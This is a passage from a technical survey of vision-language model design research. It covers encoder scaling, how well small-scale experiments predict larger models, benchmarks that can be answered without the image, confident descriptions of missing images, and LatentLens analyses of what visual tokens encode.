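| Charts and text | 26.8 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| Vision-centric | 2.7 | −0.8 | 4.3 |
| Overall | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

With trained encoders, the gap between CLIP and DINOv2 shrank on general questions and reversed on vision-centric ones, but it grew on knowledge questions and on those about charts and text. The overall gap hardly changed. On ChartQA, the extra data raised CLIP's score from 47.7 to 59.4 but DINOv2's only from 15.4 to 18.6. DINOv2 apparently started with too little information about text to benefit much from the new examples.

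The reversal on vision-centric tasks is weak evidence. DINOv2's lead of 0.8 points could easily be noise, because each vision-centric average has a standard error of about one point and there is only one run per setting. Training the encoder on 5 million examples raised DINOv2's average from 49.3 to 52.0, but it also lowered CLIP's from 53.5 to 51.2, which accounts for nearly half of the swing between the last two columns. The model with frozen CLIP still had the highest average of the four.

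Training on the larger dataset probably also involved about seven times as many weight updates, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of longer training. Training for seven passes through the 737,000 examples would be a useful control.

### Encoders up to 7 billion parameters

A much clearer reversal appears when the encoder itself grows. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP and Web-DINO, part of their Web-SSL family of self-supervised encoders, on identical images at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion parameters. At 2 billion, CLIP did better on average.

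CLIP's scores mostly levelled off after 3 billion parameters. Web-DINO's average kept rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count, and overtook CLIP's at 5 billion. So a comparison of the two training objectives would have favoured CLIP's at 2 billion parameters but Web-DINO's at 7 billion.

Training length mattered too, but only for some skills. Extending the 7B Web-DINO's training from 2 billion to 8 billion images, which meant repeating the collection, left its vision-centric scores about the same. Its scores on charts and text kept improving until they caught up with CLIP's.

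The benefit of a larger encoder also depends on its training data. Fan and colleagues trained 1B, 2B and 3B versions on ImageNet-1k, a much smaller set of photographs that mostly show a single object, and the larger versions did no better than the smaller ones. Anyone who had trained only on ImageNet would have wrongly concluded that size doesn't help self-supervised encoders.

CLIP may have levelled off partly because its settings suit smaller encoders, since Fan and colleagues used each method's standard training recipe at every size. The reversal also has limited practical value so far. With 224-pixel images, the 7B Web-DINO averaged 55.2 after seeing 8 billion images, while SigLIP averaged 55.4 with only 0.4 billion parameters, though it had seen 45 billion image-text pairs. The 2024 preference for language-supervised encoders still makes sense at ordinary sizes.

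When total computation is fixed, a larger encoder leaves less for everything else. Brown and colleagues compared encoders from 0.05 to 0.92 billion parameters at equal total computation, so the larger ones trained on fewer tokens. They found that larger encoders did not automatically improve visual understanding. When they repeated the size comparison in a 4B model, their default 0.4B encoder did about as well as a larger one at every training budget, so in this case the small-scale choice held at the larger scale.

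The recommended encoder can also change with backbone size for efficiency reasons alone. *SmolVLM* (2025) reports that replacing a 93-million-parameter encoder with a 428-million-parameter one improved a VLM with a 360-million-parameter backbone by 11.6%, but still recommends the smaller encoder for that backbone because it is more efficient. With a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, the extra 335 million parameters are a much smaller relative increase in model size.

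### Apollo's case for small experiments

Zohar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apollo*, argue that small experiments are usually good enough. They designed 21 video VLM variants that differ in architecture, frame sampling, training strategy or data mixture. They trained each variant with four Qwen backbones, of 0.5, 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, for a total of 84 models.

The 4B scores predicted the 7B scores well, with R² = 0.938, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. The 0.5B scores predicted them much less well, with R² below 0.8. Zohar and colleagues also varied the training set from 75,000 to 1 million examples and found that the 4B scores stopped becoming better predictors at around 500,000. They call this transfer of results from smaller to larger models "scaling consistency" and conclude that researchers can choose designs using models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters.

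Results from the 4B backbone support their view that size itself matters. That backbone came from an older Qwen generation, and its variants scored no better than the 1.5B ones, but they predicted the 7B results better. This could be a peculiarity of that model, since there was only one such backbone.

The experiment tests no models larger than 7B. Zohar and colleagues extend their fitted trend to predict an R² of about 0.86 for 32B models and 0.84 for 72B, and say that larger sizes need further testing.

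Even at 7B, where R² is 0.938, individual designs can change rank. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.938), or about 0.25, times that of the 7B scores. If the 21 variants' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, a typical prediction is off by about 1 point, and the predicted difference between two variants by about 1.4. Two designs whose 4B scores differ by one point could well finish in the opposite order at 7B.

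R² compares scores, but a correlation between rankings would have the same weakness. If dᵢ is the change in variant i's rank between the two sizes, the rank correlation for n variants is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If the 1st and 2nd of the 21 ranked variants swapped places, as did the 3rd and 4th, and so on up to the 19th and 20th, ten comparisons between neighbouring designs would reverse, but ρ would still be 1 − 120/9,240 = 0.987. The correlation would stay high because the good variants would still rank far above the bad ones.

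The Apollo and Web-SSL results are compatible because Apollo enlarged the VLM's backbone and training set, while the Web-SSL reversal came from enlarging the encoder. Apollo's result is a good reason to trust a small experiment that finds a large effect, but a much weaker reason to trust one that chooses between two options that perform similarly.

### Predictions for larger backbones

A later study tested predictions well above 7B. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, trained more than 150 VLMs on 34 language backbones with the same SigLIP encoder and recipe. Their formula predicts a VLM's average score P from the backbone's ability on text benchmarks, S, and the amount of multimodal training data, D, in billions of tokens:

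$$P = \hat{A}S + (B_0 - B_mS)\ln D + P_0$$

The other symbols are fitted constants. After fitting the formula on backbones of up to 8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues predicted the starting scores of VLMs built on Qwen2.5-72B to within 2 points. This is good evidence that backbone effects can be predicted across a ninefold increase in size when the rest of the recipe stays fixed.

The interaction term BₘS means that stronger backbones gain less from extra data. With the constants fitted to base models (Â = 0.212, Bₘ = 0.0078), going from 10 to 100 billion tokens shrinks the predicted gap between two backbones by about 9%, too little to change their order.

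But the order can change between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For each such pair, Li and colleagues fitted a separate line, score = α + β ln D, and calculated where the two lines cross:

$$\ln D^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{tuned}}-\alpha_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{base}}-\beta_{\text{tuned}}}$$

The tuned version usually starts ahead, but the base version improves faster. The base version was estimated to overtake the tuned one at 85 billion tokens for Llama-3.2-1B and 235 billion for Gemma-2-9B, with a median of 141 billion across the pairs in which the base version improved faster. For Falcon3-10B, the tuned version improved faster. These estimates come from fitted lines, so they depend on the trends continuing. Still, the Prismatic comparison of Vicuna with Llama-2 used only 665,000 examples, and its finding of no reliable difference may not apply to VLMs trained on trillions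 of tokens.

Zhao and colleagues found some support for testing visual token counts on small backbones. Across 26 released models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the error rate fitted this formula well:

$$L(N,R)=e_\infty+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{R^\beta}$$

The scaling formula predicts error as the sum of a term that falls with backbone size, a term that falls with the number of visual tokens, and the error that remains however large both become. Because the two effects add, extra tokens should reduce error by the same amount at any backbone size. A version that multiplies the two effects had 53% more squared error. The constants differ between families, though. Error falls faster with backbone size than with token count in Qwen models, but faster with token count in InternVL models. This result would therefore justify extrapolating within a family but not from one family to another.

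Average scores can also hide cases in which a smaller model beats a larger one on a particular task. *On the Limits of Scale* found 375 such cases among 19 models from four families. Thirteen types of task showed the pattern in more than one family, and multi-image spatial reasoning was among the most affected.

Even comparing models of equal size can mislead if the best size grows faster with the training budget for one design than for the other. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) estimates that, counting only the language model's computation, the best model size grows with the training budget C as C^0.570 without a vision encoder and as C^0.464 with one. With a hundredfold larger budget, the best model would be about 14 times as large without an encoder but only 8.5 times as large with one. So if the same size is best for both designs at a small budget, no single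 size would be best for both at a much larger one.

### Whether mechanisms persist

All of these studies predict scores, but a larger model could reach a similar score through a different internal mechanism. There is much less evidence about mechanisms.

Fan and colleagues measured how well Web-DINO's representations of images matched Llama-3.1's representations of the captions, without training either model on the other. The match improved slightly as Web-DINO grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, and more when it was trained on more images. This suggests that the encoder's representations become more language-like with scale, but it doesn't show how a VLM uses them.

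*RECAP* (2026) looked for attention heads that return to the image while a VLM is reasoning. On every backbone tested, the top ten heads were at most 4% of all heads but accounted for at least 53% of the signal, and they clustered in the middle third of the layers. Probes on these heads also predicted the correctness of the next 20 tokens better than probes on random heads did. A few middle-layer heads may therefore serve this function in many VLMs. Showing that they serve the same function at different model sizes would require matching interventions in a small and a large model from one family.

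Buzeta and colleagues provide the most encouraging example, since the shift they found in a 12-layer transformer also appeared in much larger Qwen models.

Studying 7B models can establish that a model uses a mechanism and, with enough designs and seeds, whether the mechanism is shared or depends on the design at that size. For a 70B model, the results provide only a prediction. It should describe a causal role, such as "the count moves from the visual tokens to the last prompt token", because layer and head numbers won't match.

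The easiest check is to repeat the most informative intervention on a larger released model with the same encoder. The 7B and 13B Prismatic baselines share their encoder, data and recipe, so a first test would need only a hundred image pairs that both models answer correctly, and no training. Gemma 3 covers a wider range, from 4B to 27B, and these sizes share a frozen encoder, although their training data may differ. Gemma 3 may also be the better choice for counting, since Che and colleagues did not find the handover to the last prompt token in LLaVA-1.5, which the Prismatic baseline copies.

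Testing whether a mechanism depends on model design in the same way at larger scale requires at least two designs at each size. The Prismatic release includes one-stage and two-stage models at both 7B and 13B, so an experimenter could measure how much the connector-only stage changes a mechanism at each size. If the one-stage and two-stage models differed at 7B but not at 13B, the next step would be to retrain the 7B pair with new random seeds, because the difference might have been specific to those two checkpoints.

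## Benchmarks that can be answered without the image

Most of the evidence about design choices so far comes from benchmark scores, and a VLM can earn some of its points without using the image. Its *blind score* is its score when it gets the questions without the images. If a new design raises the blind score along with the normal one, part of the apparent improvement has nothing to do with vision.

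### Cambrian-1's test with images withheld

Tong and colleagues tested their 23 VLMs with and without images and compared the average scores with random guessing. On ScienceQA, MMMU, AI2D and MathVista (maths problems with figures), withholding the images lowered the average score by less than 5 points. Scores dropped more on TextVQA and GQA, but were still nearly 40 points above random guessing without images. On MMVP and MME Perception, the models did worse than random guessing when the images were withheld.

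A benchmark with a small drop is hardly useful for distinguishing good encoders from bad ones. Among the models trained without a connector-only stage, the one with the segmentation encoder SAM ViT-L had the lowest average, but it scored 34.5 on MMMU, the same as the model with CLIP. On GQA, the SAM model scored 39.9 and the CLIP model 62.3. Including poor encoders also reduces the average drop, since a model that gets little from the image loses little without it. The drops would probably be larger with only the better encoders.

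Tong and colleagues' TextVQA prompts include words that text-recognition software had already extracted from the image. If the blind test kept those words, the models still had part of the image's content. That would be a simpler explanation for the TextVQA result than strong language bias, which is how Tong and colleagues interpret it. The SAM model scored 42.4 on TextVQA but only 2.7 on OCRBench, so it was probably relying on the prompt. This also helps explain why encoders with almost no reading ability still averaged about 18.7 on charts and text, since TextVQA accounts for about 11 of those points.

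The MMVP result probably comes from how the benchmark is scored. It has 300 images, but the scores move in steps of 1/150, which suggests that a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. If the two images in a pair share a question but have different answers, a blind model that always gives the same answer to the same question gets every pair wrong. Random guessing between two options gets a quarter of the pairs right.

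### How a blind model finds the answer

Some questions need only world knowledge. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how tall a refrigerator is, which a model can answer from typical appliance sizes.

Other questions have predictable answers. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, are "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42.

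The options can also make the answer easier to guess without the image. Tong and colleagues show an MMBench question with four options, two of which are "nan", a placeholder for missing data. Ruling those two out raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in two.

Finally, the model may have seen the test item in training. Tong and colleagues found 63% of ScienceQA's test images and 47% of AI2D's in their full training collection, but none in LLaVA's 665,000 examples. They note that a matching image may not come with the same question. Only leaked text can help a model that isn't shown the image, and outsiders can't search most commercial models' pretraining data for that text.

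### Correcting a comparison of two backbones

Here is a hypothetical example, with invented scores for two VLMs that differ only in their language backbone:

| | With images | Without images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone A | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Backbone B | 65 | 49 | 16 |

B is 5 points better with images and 4 points better without them, so only 1 point reflects better use of the image. With s for the normal score and b for the blind score, the corrected gain is

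$$(s_B-b_B)-(s_A-b_A)$$

The corrected gain is an interaction between the backbone and the presence of the image. It includes the noise from four scores, so a corrected gain of 1 point from one training run per backbone could easily be chance.

The same reasoning applies to the Idefics2 study's ranking of the language backbone (a gain of 5.1 points) above the encoder (3.3 points). Changing the encoder should barely affect the blind score, so most of the 3.3 points would remain after the correction. If the new backbone raised the blind score by more than 1.8 points, the encoder upgrade would have the larger corrected gain. That seems quite possible for a backbone with much more general knowledge. Testing this would require blind scores for the models before and after each swap, separately for each benchmark and with several training runs. The released Prismatic models would allow a similar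 test with Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral, without new training.

Later results suggest that whether gains come from the language model or from vision depends on the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues compared LLaVA-OneVision with three sizes of language model. On MMMU, using a larger language model raised the blind score (the score without visual input) by more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, the blind score stayed flat and the gains came from vision.

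In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) paired three vision encoders with language models pretrained on different proportions of reasoning text, such as code and mathematics. More reasoning text improved knowledge and vision-centric scores with all three encoders, while the results on general questions and text reading varied by encoder. They conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from the language model. But the knowledge score covers the four benchmarks on which the scores of Cambrian-1's models fell least without images, so some of the knowledge gain may come from getting better at answering without the image.

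Subtraction has a problem of its own, because a model may be able to answer the same question both from knowledge and from the image. Suppose that the image lets a model answer a fraction v of the questions, independently of whether it could answer them blind. Then

$$s=1-(1-b)(1-v),\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

In the example, v is 15/55 = 27% for backbone A and 16/51 = 31% for backbone B, so B's advantage in using the image is 4 points, compared with 1 point by subtraction. Subtraction penalises B because B already answers more of the questions that the image would have helped with correctly without it. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since questions that are easy with the image are probably easy without it, so it makes sense to report s and b alongside any corrected figure.

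### Filtering out the easy questions

Benchmark designers have known for years that some questions can be answered without the image. VQA v2 (2017) paired each question with two similar images for which the correct answers differ. MMStar (2024) excluded questions that language models could answer without the image, and its final set was then selected by hand. The first step in building MMMU-Pro was to remove the MMMU questions that text-only models answered correctly.

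Stronger models can still answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the images, despite the benchmark's filter. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave its 1,730 questions to three leading models from 2025 without the images. GPT-5.1 answered 48% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50% and Gemini 3 Pro 45%. Across six benchmarks and four models, accuracy without images averaged 70 to 80% of accuracy with them.

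That ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 80% with images and guesses randomly without them would still have a ratio of 63%. MMMU-Pro's questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. GPT-5.1 scored 23 points above that without images and gained another 28 with them, so the images contributed more than the text did beyond chance.

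In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 23,250 questions from 18 current benchmarks, using five text-only models and eight attempts per question. Without the images, accuracy was 67% on AI2D and 51% on MMMU. They removed 41% of the questions as answerable from the text alone, then removed others that were too easy or faulty. This left 96% of ZeroBench and 16% of MMMU.

*DatBench* (2026) filters out questions that too many models answer correctly without the image, and it sets the threshold separately for each dataset. A quarter of the models should get a four-option question right by guessing, so the threshold for those questions has to be higher than that.

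Brown, Yang and colleagues also tested what a model could learn from a benchmark's own patterns. They split each test set into five parts, trained a text-only Qwen2-7B on four of them, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every question. These are the blind scores before and after that training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
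| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |

MMMU has few patterns to learn, but GPT-4o answered 52% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so it relied mostly on knowledge. CV-Bench has more patterns to learn. A simple statistical model that used only features of the text scored 56% on it, slightly more than the score of about 54% that Tong and colleagues' CLIP-based VLM got with images. The statistical model learned from other answers in the test set, which the VLM never saw, but a VLM trained on similarly generated questions could pick up some of the same patterns. A difference of a few points on CV-Bench is therefore weak evidence about an encoder.

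Some newer benchmarks have the same weaknesses. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, although removing the images lowered scores on other tasks by up to 60 points. Many of the remaining scores without images came from giving the same answer every time. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks where the task is to judge whether a question is answerable from its image. In two of them, a classifier given only the question text could separate answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly.

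### Whether filtering changes the rankings

Yuan and colleagues compared 27 models on the full and filtered question sets. The average score fell by 20% after filtering, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. This is reassuring for comparing very different models, but less so for judging design choices worth a few points. The filtered scores ranged from 25 to 67, and models with similar scores can still swap places, as Apollo's variants did.

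Asadi and colleagues found a larger change after removing every question that at least one of their three models had answered without the image. GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points on the full MMMU-Pro but trailed by 1 point on the remaining 428 questions. The 1-point difference is well within sampling error, but the loss of the 8-point lead means that GPT-5.1's whole advantage came from the removed questions.

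This kind of filtering also distorts absolute scores. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance if every question has five options. The filter keeps only questions on which a model's guess from the text is wrong, so any remaining reliance on the text will produce mistakes. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

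### A missing image is an unusual input

Asadi and colleagues use the term *mirage* for cases where a model receives no image but describes one without expressing any doubt. On 200 questions with the images removed, the models tested did this more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark testing, most did it 90 to 100% of the time. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57 to 75% across 14 models, tested with blank, unrelated and relevant images.

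A model's score without the image depends on whether it responds as if the image were there. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most subject areas. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image uses patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. Whether or not they are right, a filter based on explicit guessing will miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

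Refusals also distort the comparison, because a model that declines to answer without an image gets a low blind score, and subtracting that score makes the model look better at using images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that eliminates mirages on blank images. This training would lower the blind score even if the model still relied on the text as much as before when given the right image. The trained model still produced some mirages when given a wrong image of the right kind, such as a different patient's scan. A wrong but realistic image is therefore a useful second control, because it is less likely to trigger a refusal.

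Placeholder images can also affect a model's answers. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) added pictures of coloured shapes to a programming problem that a model can solve with either recursion or a loop. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never used recursion without a picture, but always used it after seeing a red heart. Random noise had no such effect on these two models. Smaller models, which interpretability researchers mostly study, were more sensitive to noise.

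### Training without images as a control

Training a model without images tests how much a model can learn from a benchmark's text, whereas withholding images from a finished VLM tests what that VLM does without them. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading VLM they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the benchmark has strong textual patterns, but it doesn't show that the VLMs used them.

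Brown, Yang and colleagues combined the two tests. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions generated in the same way as VSI-Bench's, with the videos included. Its score rose by 20.4 points when tested with the videos and by 18.8 when tested without them, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without visual input. A design study that fine-tunes on data resembling its benchmarks could mistake this kind of gain for better visual understanding.

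Han and colleagues found that training a model without images can raise its scores when it is tested with images. Before the usual instruction-tuning stage, they added one with the images removed. In their better model, this raised the knowledge score from 29.0 to 31.3 and the overall score from 38.6 to 39.6, but the score for charts and text fell from 23.6 to 22.6. The extra stage can't have taught the model to see, but it may have taught it the answer format and how to answer from knowledge.

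### Same question, different image

This problem is harder for interpretability researchers because they want to explain individual answers. If a VLM says that a banana is yellow, tracing how it reached that answer may reveal a fact stored in the language backbone and nothing about vision.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs that a model was answering without using the image it had been given. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same response without the image. On balanced sets, linear probes on Qwen3-VL-32B's activations identified these answers with 72% accuracy for radiology questions and 58% for MMMU-Pro, where chance is 50%. But an answer would get the same label if the model read the image correctly and found what it expected. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

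Pairs of images that require different answers to the same question work better. World knowledge, answer frequencies and clues in the options are then identical in both runs, so they can't explain why the answer changes. A model that gives a fixed answer without using the image can't get both right, and random guessing among k options gets both right on only 1/k² of the pairs. Activation patching between the two images can then trace how a visual difference affects the answer.

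Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered classic optical illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal, so that the right answer reversed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% on the original images to 4% on the altered ones. An experimenter who used only the originals and traced how GPT-5 reached its correct answers would probably have been studying recall rather than perception.

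Pairs need a control for difficulty, since a model may fail to see a small change. Sun and colleagues made matching images without the parts that create the illusion, and there GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97% to 52%. They compare the two drops with the ratio

$$R=\frac{\text{drop on illusions}}{\text{drop on controls}}=\frac{87.3}{44.3}\approx 1.97$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that memory is overriding the image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a ratio of 0.13, which Sun and colleagues attribute to weak visual processing. Two models can therefore fail on the same altered image for different reasons. The most useful pairs for a patching study are those that the model answers correctly both times, because they show that it can detect the difference.

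## LatentLens and a grid of three encoders by three language models

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, examined what visual tokens encode, which benchmark scores don't show. They built nine VLMs by joining each of three vision encoders to each of three language backbones. The backbones looked very different when measured with one tool and much the same when measured with another.

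### Nine models from six parts

The encoders are CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and the language models are OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For each pair, Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector, a three-layer network. They trained all nine connectors on the same detailed image captions, which average 167 words, for 12,000 steps with eight examples per step.

Because the grid contains every combination, it can show whether an encoder has the same effect with each backbone. These are the models' caption scores, on a scale from 1 to 10 with GPT-4o as the judge:

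| | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 6.60 | 6.75 | 4.30 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.79 | 6.95 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.08 | 6.77 | 4.54 |

Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 lowers the score by 2.3 to 2.5 points with every backbone, so the size of this drop hardly depends on the backbone. SigLIP scores higher than CLIP with two backbones and lower with the third, but these differences are small and each combination was run only once.

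The grid separates the effect of the encoder from that of the language model, but it doesn't separate the effects of the encoders' individual properties. SigLIP takes 384-pixel images and the other two take 336-pixel images, and the three also differ in training data and objective.

### How LatentLens labels a visual token

Researchers had mostly used two "lenses" to put visual tokens into words. EmbeddingLens finds the entries in the backbone's input vocabulary whose vectors are most similar to the visual token. The logit lens applies the backbone's output matrix instead. Both compare every layer with one fixed list of words and word fragments. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) raises the further objection that output-matrix lenses can't distinguish a meaning already in the visual token from one the backbone added.

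LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in context, taken from inside the backbone:

1. Run about three million short descriptions through the backbone as ordinary text. They come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with phrases describing their parts.
2. At eight layers, store the vector for each word in its context, keeping at most 20 vectors per vocabulary entry.
3. Run an image through the VLM and take a visual token's vector h at any layer.
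4. Compare h with every stored vector r, including those from other layers, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h,r)=\frac{h\cdot r}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

5. Return the five closest words and the phrases they came from.

For example, one close match for a patch showing part of a building is "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. The context makes clear that the word means floors, not tales.

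GPT-5 then judges the five words, without their phrases, against the image with the patch marked. The token counts as interpretable if at least one word names something in the patch, is more loosely related to the patch, or names something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

This test is lenient. About 16% of the matches describe something outside the patch, so an "interpretable" token doesn't necessarily describe its own location. A connector trained for only 100 steps scored about 12%, which gives a rough floor.

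### Same models, different lenses

Across the nine models and six released VLMs, LatentLens made an average of 68% of visual tokens interpretable over layers, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for the logit lens.

With EmbeddingLens, 34 to 62% of visual tokens were interpretable in the OLMo models and 20 to 50% in the LLaMA3 models, but under 20% in the Qwen2 models. A researcher who used only this lens would probably conclude that visual tokens become word-like in some backbones and not in others. With LatentLens, however, 60 to 85% of tokens were interpretable at every layer in nearly all the models, and the lowest values, at the final layer of some OLMo models, were about 53%.

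The logit lens creates a similar false contrast. Krojer and colleagues also tried Tuned Lens, which trains a small correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. They tested it on the three models where the logit lens did worst and the one where it did best:

| Percentage interpretable | Logit lens | Tuned Lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 + SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3 + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
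| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

OLMo with CLIP has almost five times as many interpretable tokens as LLaMA3 with SigLIP when measured with the logit lens. With LatentLens, it leads LLaMA3 with SigLIP by 10 points, and LLaMA3 with DINOv2 overtakes both.

A measured difference between two models can come from what their tokens encode or from how well the lens fits each model. One way to separate these causes is to test the lens in each backbone on ordinary text, where the right answer is known. If EmbeddingLens can't recover a sentence's topic from Qwen2's middle layers, its failure on visual tokens there is weak evidence about what those tokens encode. Giving the judge labels from the wrong image would also help, because a lens that returns the same vague words for every image would still score well with mismatched labels.

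LatentLens itself had a problem of this kind. Among the six released models, it initially scored 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 78% on Molmo-72B, but only 33 to 35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added that the low scores came from a few stored text vectors, which they call hub neighbours, that had become the closest match for most visual tokens regardless of the image. They removed the hubs by standardising each dimension, separately for images and text, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for the two low-scoring models and Qwen2-VL-7B then stayed at roughly 50 to 80% across all layers.

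Much of the apparent weakness in two large VLMs therefore came from the lens. Krojer and colleagues report the correction only for the three models whose scores had dropped most, but a fair comparison would apply it to all 15.

The Molmo results also weaken the case for a backbone effect. EmbeddingLens scored 70% on Molmo-72B, which Krojer and colleagues attribute to an OLMo backbone. But the Molmo release lists Qwen2 as the backbone of both Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B. If the release is right, EmbeddingLens did worst on Qwen2 in the grid but very well on a larger, further-trained Qwen2, so its low scores aren't a fixed property of that model family.

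Tokens can be highly interpretable and still lack what a task needs. LLaMA3 with DINOv2 has the highest LatentLens score in the table above, yet its captions are among the worst in the grid. For images of printed words, the closest matches with CLIP can be the printed words themselves, while with DINOv2 they are generic words such as "screenshot". Both kinds of match can count as interpretable, but only matches to the printed words would help a VLM read the text.

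### Changing the connector's training

Krojer and colleagues retrained the OLMo and CLIP model with one change at a time. The last column shows how many of a token's five closest words stayed the same, on average:

| Change | Interpretable (%) | Words in common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | |
| Different random seed | 72.7 | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | 72.1 | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8 | 1.8 |
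| Backbone also trained | 77.8 | 1.9 |
| Trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" | 38.1 | 0.0 |

Changing the seed leaves the percentage of interpretable tokens almost unchanged but replaces half of the words, often with similar ones. For this pair, the finding that the tokens are interpretable is therefore stable, while the exact labels depend partly on the checkpoint. Any comparison of labels between two designs needs this seed comparison as a baseline.

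Interpretability was 5.5 points higher when the backbone was trained, but this difference could be chance because the evaluation used only 100 patches per model. With that sample size, a percentage near 72 has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Averaging over layers reduces this error only slightly if the same patches look similar at every layer.

The drop in the last row is too large for that. In that version, the model only had to say whether an object was in the top or bottom of the image, and most of the remaining matches were a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". At least in this pair, word-like visual tokens therefore depend on training the connector to support descriptions. Connecting an encoder to a language model doesn't automatically produce them.

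### Early visual tokens and middle-layer text

LatentLens can match a visual token with text from any stored layer. These matches unexpectedly showed that visual tokens entering the backbone mostly resemble text from its middle layers, not its first ones. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the closest matches for a token at the input come from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches come from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token is taken from. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also report it in all six released VLMs, although in Qwen2-VL the leap is only to layer 4.

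The proposed explanation is that the encoder has already combined information from across the image, as a backbone's early layers do for words in a sentence, so visual tokens would reach the backbone partly processed. Visual tokens also change little as they pass through the frozen backbones. The cosine similarity between a visual token and its own input often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often falls below 0.4 by layer 4.

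I suspect vector length explains part of this. Visual token vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors in these models, and each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. An update one-hundredth as long as the vector can turn it by at most 0.6 degrees, so a very long vector keeps its direction unless the updates are long too. This could explain why a visual token keeps matching the same text layer, though not why it matches a middle layer to begin with.

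In an earlier study, *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the input. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B with a linear connector trained on captions and then instruction data. They then applied sparse autoencoders, one per layer, that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text activations. In the early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed visual tokens poorly and used unusually many features. Reconstruction, sparsity and the match between feature descriptions and image content all settled at around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the early layers.

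The two findings are mostly compatible. An autoencoder trained on layer 2 learns only the features of layer-2 text, so a visual token that resembles layer-8 text won't match them. Both studies find that visual tokens in early layers don't resemble text from those layers, and LatentLens also finds that they resemble text from later layers. The LatentLens results suggest that much of the meaning is there from the start, whereas the autoencoder study alone might suggest that the backbone takes 18 layers to translate the image into language.

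The timing still differs, since visual tokens in some of the grid's models match text from the same layer by about layer 8. The backbones, training data and measures also differ. Venhoff and colleagues measured squared error without adjusting for vector length, so a token whose vector is ten times as long gets a hundred times the error for the same relative accuracy. A direct test would take visual tokens at Gemma's input, rescale them to the length of text tokens, and apply the autoencoders from later layers. These autoencoders already exist, so the test needs no new training.

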